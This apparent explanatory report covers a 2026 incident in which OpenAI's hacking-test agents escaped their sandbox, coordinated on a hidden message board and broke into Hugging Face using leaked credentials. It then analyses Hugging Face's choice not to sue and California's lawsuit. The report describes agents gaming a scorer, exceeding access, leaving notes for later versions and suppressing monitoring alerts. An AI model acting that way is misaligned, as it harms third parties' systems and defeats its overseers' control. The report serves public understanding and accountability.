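# Why California sued OpenAI over the July 2026 Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face declined to

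## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company did not want to sue, but in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on behalf of the public. The case could help settle who is responsible when software does damage that no person ordered.

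### The companies, the agents and the test

OpenAI develops AI models and sells access to them, most famously through ChatGPT. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. Some of that material is public and some is private.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and given a task to carry out by itself over many steps. A developer can start thousands of agents from one model, each with its own task and workspace, so two models could produce the hundreds of agents involved in the incident.

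Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests what the model can do, including things it does not want customers to do. It runs these tests in sandboxes, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with limits on what code a model can run and on whether its actions can reach the outside world. The test in this case, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but the agents could fetch standard software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet.

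Some of the tasks probably had no solution, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the trouble mostly to agents that had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Two staff members of METR, an AI-evaluation group, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices.

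Two models powered the agents that got into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an experimental research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Both ran without the commercial products' standing instructions, the filters that stop a model from pursuing high-risk hacking, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI left off the filters because it wanted to see the models' full ability, which filters would have hidden. That is a sensible reason for a test, but it meant safety depended almost entirely on the test environment containing the agents. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the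 tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

### From the test environment into Hugging Face

The agents' misuse of the package service began before July. In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another there, and in early July heavy agent activity knocked the service out. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. (California counts these weeks among the warnings that OpenAI missed.)

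On 8 July agents found a new way through the rebuilt service to the internet. The same day they set up a new message board inside the service, and within a few hours of the first message more than 50 agents were using it. On 9 July an agent took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing company, which gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July another agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the others.

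The intrusion itself began early on Saturday 11 July. Agents used the credentials they had found to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information, including more credentials. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. OpenAI calculates that they then took less than 13 hours to get from a single compromised workload to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work as one). They spent 12 July collecting keys and passwords, and copied source code early on 13 July.

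Accounts of the attack differ on its length because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face traced the whole campaign from 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days, including the agents' time on the outside base. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* separates that period from the roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face itself, which is the figure in California's complaint. It is not entirely clear how the attack ended. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July but could not establish why. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement on the incident, credited Hugging Face's staff and their AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity.

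OpenAI said in July that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and had gone there to cheat. METR later read the agents' messages and written reasoning, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they assumed, from reading a paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier and passed.

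Some of the agents' reasoning also touched on whether they should be doing this. One agent wrote that the plan to use a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Such passages contained enough information for a monitor, in principle, to recognise the action as out of bounds, though they don't show what, if anything, an agent understands.

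### The scale of the attack

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Both groups were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for the test.

These are estimates. The investigators had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but could redact non-public information from the result.

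Hugging Face instead counted actions, which are single logged steps by the attacker, such as commands. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay it later put online, gives the exact total as 17,613. Most of these actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's account, but the few that worked gradually opened a path. The log starts on 9 July, so it also includes steps the agents took on the outside base before they reached Hugging Face's own servers.

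### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data, and a combination of those signals revealed the intruder. To analyze the log, staff first tried leading commercial AI models. These refused because the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. By its account, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider.

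On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It wrote that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them. The attacker had still not been publicly identified when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story four days later.

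OpenAI did not know at first that it was involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents were by then also attacking. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI system. From that exchange, OpenAI realised the two incidents were one, as *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts from a talk the company gave in August. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

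California's account is harsher. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alarm came first, on 19 July. The difference is fairly small, because the alarm concerned later activity in OpenAI's network, came six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face, and could be connected to the attack only with Hugging Face's information. In both versions, OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means earlier detection was technically possible.

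### What the agents reached

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It said it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and that the software it distributes was clean. It was still checking whether the intruder had touched customer or partner data.

OpenAI's August report is more detailed and describes a more serious breach. Agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's internal network and its staff messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied users' private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one account that held material for a related hacking test. They put some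 private data into public datasets on the platform, in at least one case encrypted. One agent changed a private source repository and submitted a draft change to Hugging Face's code, which never became part of the product.

So the agents had the means to do far more harm than anyone has found. OpenAI has reported no effect on its own customers' data. The known damage to Hugging Face is the exposed data and code, plus the cleanup. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced many more credentials than it knew the agents had taken, hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to change their access tokens.

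### The lawsuit

Bonta, the attorney general, filed the complaint on behalf of the People of the State of California on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state has yet to name. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the 31-page filing accuses OpenAI of developing and testing its technology without adequate safeguards. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues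 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. The state has not yet proved its allegations, and OpenAI can respond by denying them or by filing a demurrer, a request that the court dismiss a claim because the alleged facts, even if true, break no law.

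## Why did Hugging Face decline to sue?

Hugging Face wanted two things from OpenAI after the July attack, neither of them compensation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, the company's co-founder and chief executive, at first praised OpenAI's collaboration. On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, he posted his requests on X, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

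He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the full records of what each agent did and which systems it touched, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for developers who use Hugging Face to build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, points out that this request was not for cash.

On 31 July CNN asked Delangue whether he might take legal action if OpenAI did not commit the computing power. "We don't want to," he said. *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes his reasons. He thought AI needed more collaboration and less conflict, and he described Hugging Face as "a tiny startup with like 200 people" that did not necessarily have the legal resources, or the will, to spend its time on lawsuits. In the same interview he called the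 attack a crime and said he wanted the law to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to such attacks. He noted that OpenAI was not the only one, since Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents the day before.

Delangue's televised remark expressed a preference and did not give up any legal claim, which normally takes a signed release, usually in exchange for something. The shortest deadline for the claims discussed below is two years, so Hugging Face could still sue until about July 2028. Delangue was also negotiating with OpenAI. He told CNN that he was having "good conversations" with the company, and a chief executive hoping for a voluntary $100 million has little reason to threaten a lawsuit or to rule one out. Novak thought he was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to take on a leading AI developer in court.

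### The claims Hugging Face could have brought

The claim that best fits the facts is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which is mostly a criminal statute but also lets victims sue. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information or caused damage, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. It could easily show the $5,000, because the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, and Hugging Face rebuilt machines and hired forensic specialists. It could recover its economic losses and ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. It could not get punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and it would generally have to pay its own lawyers. The Act also bars civil suits over negligently designed software, so Hugging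 Face could not win just by showing that OpenAI had built an insecure test environment.

California's own computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, is more favorable to victims. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed, and the "causes" wording fits a company whose agents did the accessing. Hugging Face would not have to show a minimum loss. It could recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether the agents had altered, damaged or deleted anything, and the court could order OpenAI to pay its legal fees. Hugging Face could also win punitive damages, but only if the violation was wilful and there was clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

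Trespass to chattels is a much older claim, for interference with someone's movable property, which courts have extended to computers. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI intentionally interfered with its servers and harmed them. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had emailed criticism of the company to thousands of Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel did, since agents took full control of at least one production machine. But it could recover only for the harm to the machines and the lost use of them, which leaves out much of the value of stolen data and source code.

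Negligence is the only one of these claims that does not require an intentional or knowing act. Hugging Face would argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to companies its agents might reach, and that its failure to take that care led to the attack. The evidence of carelessness is fairly good, since OpenAI acknowledges both the disabled safeguards and the earlier trouble with its package service. Recovering damages would be harder, because California courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, unless the two sides have a special relationship. The state's Supreme Court applied that rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to local businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak. Staff time and consultants' fees look a lot like purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court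 that tampering with its servers and data counts as property damage.

### Intent when software did the hacking

The two computer crime laws and trespass to chattels all require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and in July no person typed the commands. When an employee hacks a rival as part of the job, a court can treat the employee's intent as the employer's. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, and courts have not settled whether its behaviour can establish the company's intent in the same way. A public interest law group that sued OpenAI in September argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

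Without such a rule, Hugging Face would have to prove that someone at OpenAI had the required intent. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and nobody there knew about the break-in while it was happening. Not knowing reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring, but it helps OpenAI dispute intent.

There is a narrow way around this. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs, people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, even if they don't want it. Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI gave hacking tasks to models with what OpenAI called "reduced cyber refusals" shortly after agents had knocked out the package service. That suggests the company knew agents might misbehave, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI knew they would almost certainly break into another company. One agent called its own plan "arguably unauthorized", which would be memorable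 evidence but would reveal little about what any employee knew.

Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But a plaintiff still has to prove intent where the claim requires it. Negligence fits the known facts best, but it is also the claim on which Hugging Face might have recovered the least.

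### Which reasons hold up?

Lack of money is only part of the explanation. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts that at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year, enough to hire good lawyers. The time a lawsuit would take is a more convincing reason. It could go on for years, and in a company of 200 people, the engineers who would have to search records and give evidence also run the platform.

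A lawsuit would also have drawn scrutiny to Hugging Face's own security. OpenAI's lawyers would have asked how an uploaded dataset could make its servers reveal confidential information, and why agents could then get so far so quickly. In a California negligence case, a victim's share of the fault reduces the damages it can recover. It's not clear whether this influenced Delangue, though a lawyer advising him would probably have raised it.

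Hugging Face also probably could not have proved losses anywhere near $100 million, even including the consultants and the rebuilding. It does not appear to have published a figure for what the attack cost it. Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the incident. Hugging Face's own analysis took only hours, so it probably spent far less on that part of the work. The computing power Delangue asked for was therefore worth more than a court was likely to award.

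Business ties probably mattered somewhat. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer and has released open-weight models, which anyone can download, through the platform. Delangue told CNN that OpenAI had been a good partner even before the intrusion. Still, he made public demands and called the attack a crime on television. Within days, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group working on AI security. Its members included Hugging Face but not OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

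A wish for data and computing power best explains Delangue's behaviour. He wanted every researcher to have OpenAI's traces. A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand them over, but probably only to Hugging Face's lawyers and experts, under a confidentiality order. Companies also tend to disclose as little as they can when they are being sued. A court hearing a private damages claim would also have had no obvious basis for making OpenAI fund other people's cyber defences.

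TechSpot says Delangue treated the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure. That position would have been awkward in court, because he called the attack "an unprecedented event", which is close to what OpenAI would say to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Some security researchers instead blamed human error, specifically a misconfigured test environment. If they are right, that strengthens the argument for negligence and weakens the one for an industry-wide response. Bonta's complaint is much closer to the researchers' view than to Delangue's.

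### What OpenAI gave, and what Nvidia's offer changed

As of 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither request, according to Constantin. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, METR's investigation and a recording of its talk at Black Hat, a security conference. This provided some of the transparency Delangue wanted, but a brief review by METR that OpenAI could redact is much less than opening the full traces to everyone. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since released the full traces or provided any of the computing power.

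OpenAI did spend money on its own security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new controls, which include using AI models more to watch other models during training and tests, would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". They may make another attack less likely, which is part of what Delangue wanted, but they don't compensate his company for this one.

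The sale to Nvidia has not changed Hugging Face's legal position. Nvidia announced the agreement on 3 September, about five weeks after the CNN interview. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The deal needs regulators' approval, and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

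A company normally keeps its legal claims when another company buys its shares. So Hugging Face would still own any claim against OpenAI, but Nvidia would control the decision to sue. Nvidia could easily afford the lawyers, but it sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it, so it may be even less eager to sue than Delangue was. This is speculation, but if talks about a sale had already begun in July, a fight with OpenAI could have complicated them.

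Hugging Face does not appear to have commented publicly on California's lawsuit. In July, Delangue said he wanted the law to hold companies accountable but also wanted less conflict, so the company could either welcome or oppose the suit.

### Why a victim's decision can leave other people's losses out

Whatever his reasons, Delangue was deciding for one company. A sensible decision for the victim can be bad for everyone else, as an example with invented numbers shows.

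Suppose an attack costs a company $2 million that it can prove in court. Suing would cost $1.5 million in unrecoverable legal fees and staff time, and the company's lawyers think it has a 50% chance of winning. On average the lawsuit would bring in $1 million, which is $500,000 less than it would cost, so the company doesn't sue.

Suppose the same attack also leads 10,000 other businesses to spend $3,000 each on checking their systems and changing passwords. That adds $30 million of harm. The victim ignores this harm when deciding whether to sue because it could not collect any of that money. None of the other businesses will hire a lawyer over $3,000 either, so nobody sues over an attack that did $32 million of harm.

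This also affects whether the developer buys safeguards beforehand. If $5 million of safeguards would have prevented the attack, they would have been well worth buying. But a developer that expects no lawsuit saves $5 million by skipping them. Even if the victim always sued, the developer would expect to pay only $1 million in damages, plus its own legal fees. Real companies also worry about their reputations and regulators, and OpenAI's spending after the attack suggests that these pressures have some effect.

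According to NVIDIA, more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and a company that relies on the platform may have had to check its own systems after the breach even if the agents never touched its data. In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta argues more broadly that people and organisations that rely on internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

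The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1982 that this gap between private and public incentives can also produce too many lawsuits. A victim deciding whether to sue ignores the costs to the defendant and the courts, as well as the benefits to other people. So Hugging Face's decision does not by itself show that someone else should have sued. That depends largely on how much harm, or risk of harm, fell on people other than Hugging Face, and nobody has yet published a reliable estimate.

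## How did California move from inquiry to lawsuit?

Bonta had been dealing with OpenAI for about two years before the July attack. He had reviewed its change of corporate structure, and in October 2025 he signed an agreement that gave him regular meetings with its executives. After the attack, he opened a formal investigation in September, served subpoenas and sued on 16 November.

### The 2025 agreement over OpenAI's structure

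OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later built its business inside a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2025 it wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Bonta, as California's attorney general, supervises charities' assets, so he could have objected. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized".

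The California Attorney General (2025) set out those concessions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can order extra precautions or halt a release, even when the release falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives any safety information the board receives.

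Bonta also gained some oversight of his own. Senior executives must be available to his office every quarter, or more often if needed, and OpenAI must give it timely information about the company's operations. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also warn him of any material change to the safety committee's authority.

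Critics disagreed about how much this achieved. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) raised unanswered questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to California and Delaware, whose attorney general also reviewed the plan. The group still thought the outcome went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

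OpenAI had to notify Bonta of corporate changes, but not of security incidents such as the July attack, in which its agents broke into someone else's computers. The power to halt a release was also of little use because the damage happened during testing. The committee's authority over model development should have extended to the hacking tests, but it is unclear what its members knew about them.

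Bonta remained free to sue because the agreement reserved all his rights and both sides accepted that it would not affect other litigation. They chose San Francisco Superior Court for any disputes about the agreement. He filed the November lawsuit in that court, but his two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the agreement.

### Fifteen other states wrote first

On 3 August Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. California did not join them. All 15 were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*, and Bonta is a Democrat. He could also talk to OpenAI directly at the quarterly meetings. Either could explain why he didn't join, but he doesn't appear to have given a reason.

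In *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird accused OpenAI of having "downplayed the severity of this breach." Her coalition's letter to OpenAI listed 11 categories of records to preserve, including records of earlier intrusions by its agents, notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely.

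Bird and her colleagues asked OpenAI to keep records and warned that a court could penalise it if evidence went missing. They did not ask it to hand anything over, although Bird presented the request as a demand for transparency. At that point they were working from news reports and what the two companies had published. They also asked OpenAI to stop testing, but they had no power to order this by letter, so complying was voluntary too.

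Alabama went further three weeks later. On 24 August its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena and an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents to any computer, account or database that month, so OpenAI could not limit its answer to Hugging Face.

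### California's investigation

Bonta announced his formal investigation in September, after OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

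By then investigators had more than one break-in to examine. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some of its agents had bypassed those organisations' security controls, and others had harmed their websites or services. Bonta said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, and he explicitly included models still in testing. OpenAI and other developers had just accepted a White House framework on internal oversight and independent audits, but it was nonbinding and did not oblige them to answer a state's questions.

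Under California's Government Code, the attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony while he is still deciding whether anyone has broken the law. He doesn't have to file a lawsuit first or show probable cause, but his demands must be relevant to the investigation and reasonably specific. The company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

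Enforcement is the weak point, because if a company refuses or sends much less than the attorney general wanted, he has to ask a court to order it to comply. The company is in contempt of court only if it disobeys that order, so it can delay for quite a while at little risk by negotiating over scope and deadlines.

### What did OpenAI hand over?

In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages described selected incidents in general terms. He accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and says it "thwarted" his investigation. He refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so his office sent at least one more than the one it announced.

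OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which took both figures from the complaint. That would leave more than 50 undisclosed to the public, although the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. The higher figure is damaging for OpenAI, but it also slightly weakens Bonta's claim of stonewalling, because investigators got it from the company.

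OpenAI had some plausible reasons for holding back records. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often produce records in batches over months. Full records of the agents' actions could also expose other organisations' passwords and security weaknesses, which would justify some redactions.

These reasons don't explain everything OpenAI withheld. It had already sent the redacted messages to people outside the company, so it would have trouble arguing that everything in them was secret, though it might want to protect the recipients' names. It had also counted the incidents, so it could presumably list them. Neither side appears to have published California's subpoenas or OpenAI's full answers, so the public has only Bonta's description of them.

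Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, whose researchers reviewed the July attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". No public evidence links the firings to California's investigation, but the former employees could be useful witnesses.

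### What a lawsuit adds to a subpoena

Bonta could have asked a court to enforce his subpoenas, which would have been quicker than a full lawsuit, but he does not appear to have tried. The lawsuit gave him access to discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The state can now require documents and written answers, question employees under oath, and make OpenAI admit or deny specific facts. OpenAI will generally have 30 days to respond to a written demand, and a judge will settle disagreements.

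California could already subpoena most of this evidence. Suing mainly gives the state more leverage over a company that resists. A judge can fine a party that disobeys a discovery order, bar it from using certain evidence, or treat disputed facts as proved. In extreme cases, the judge can decide the whole case against it.

Suppose the state asks for a list of all the incidents and the date OpenAI noticed each one. During the investigation, OpenAI could send a partial list and argue about the rest. In a lawsuit, the judge could order a complete list by a fixed date. If OpenAI still refused, the judge could eventually have the trial proceed on the assumption that staff noticed the earlier escapes in time to prevent the July attack. That risk would give OpenAI a strong reason to produce the list.

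Bonta seems to have sued partly to find out what happened. According to Boone, Bonta wrote that the full extent of OpenAI's violations and the risk of future harm were unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He also wants a court to change how OpenAI operates, which a subpoena cannot do.

Discovery has drawbacks for him too. OpenAI can demand documents from the state in return. A demurrer does not automatically halt discovery, but a judge may agree to pause it. As in a private lawsuit, a confidentiality order could keep the agents' full traces from outside researchers. Either side could also subpoena Hugging Face as a witness. Delangue did not want to spend the company's time on a lawsuit, but his engineers may have to search their records and testify anyway.

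### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded in the press on the day Bonta sued, in a statement that *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes at length from CNBC. The company said that since the attack it had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", meaning cases where a model departs from its instructions or goals. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for finding and disclosing more cases.

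OpenAI then objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" when all the leading developers have found the same problem. It said it took misalignment seriously and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. It wanted to share information and advance practical safety standards for the whole industry.

The list of steps is largely accurate. The technical report was detailed and often embarrassing for OpenAI, and METR's investigation provided useful outside scrutiny, although it was brief and OpenAI could redact the findings. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 organisations, some of which might not otherwise have known that agents had interfered with their systems.

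OpenAI did not address the specific complaint about the subpoenas in this statement. A company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator asks for. OpenAI says it engaged constructively, which conflicts with Bonta's account, and the company will have to be more specific in court.

### Did California single out OpenAI?

OpenAI is right that other developers have similar problems. Anthropic, a rival, disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI's approach to containment may therefore have been fairly normal.

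State officials have also focused more on OpenAI than on its competitors. The 15 attorneys general wrote four days after Anthropic's disclosure but did not mention Anthropic. Bonta does not appear to have subpoenaed or sued any other developer over break-ins by its agents.

Other AI companies are also under scrutiny. On the day his office served the September subpoena, Bonta told a business conference that it was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Rob Bonta*, Cheng (2026) quotes him calling the work "all hands on deck". Duball also reports a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

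There are fair reasons for starting with OpenAI. About 700 of its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the company has admitted losing control more than 80 times. Bonta also says it obstructed his investigation, and he hasn't publicly accused Anthropic of that. Comparing developers properly would require the same figures from each, including how many tests it ran, how often agents escaped and how quickly staff noticed. Without those figures, it's unclear whether a developer with few reported incidents has safer tests or just worse monitoring.

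The objection is probably a weak legal defence. An attorney general does not have to sue every possible offender at once. A selective enforcement defence generally succeeds only if the defendant shows deliberate discrimination on an improper basis, such as religion or political speech. OpenAI has not publicly claimed such discrimination.

OpenAI's argument could help the state, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the July attack. It might do better to argue that its precautions matched those of its competitors. Courts consider normal industry practice when judging whether a company behaved reasonably, but they can also find that the whole industry was careless.

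A better version of the objection is that other developers may publish less for fear that their disclosures will be used against them. According to Boone, Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and with its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. But Bonta is also suing because he thinks OpenAI disclosed too little. If a court punishes the company mainly for misleading the public, its competitors will have a reason to disclose more.

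### Did Hugging Face's decision influence Bonta?

Delangue said on 31 July that Hugging Face did not want to sue, and Bonta filed his case three and a half months later. No public evidence shows that Hugging Face's position led to the lawsuit.

Bonta has given other reasons for suing. "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," he wrote in his newsletter the week of the filing, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had sued because the company disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure. His office's announcement of the lawsuit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), stressed the cost to the public of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

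Other states' actions also suggest that Hugging Face's choice mattered little. Bird and her colleagues wrote to OpenAI only three days after Delangue's interview, when his company could still have reversed its decision. They cited the danger to their own citizens and did not discuss whether Hugging Face would sue.

Hugging Face's decision not to sue may have influenced Bonta indirectly. If the company had gone to court in August, a judge might already have been overseeing the release of evidence, and Bonta might have waited to see what came out. But that case would have centred on one break-in, while he was asking about every incident OpenAI knew of. His dispute with OpenAI over the subpoenas is a more likely trigger, since he complains about it at length and sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena he announced. That is still an inference, because he may have intended to sue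 from the start.

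## How can a state sue when the victim will not?

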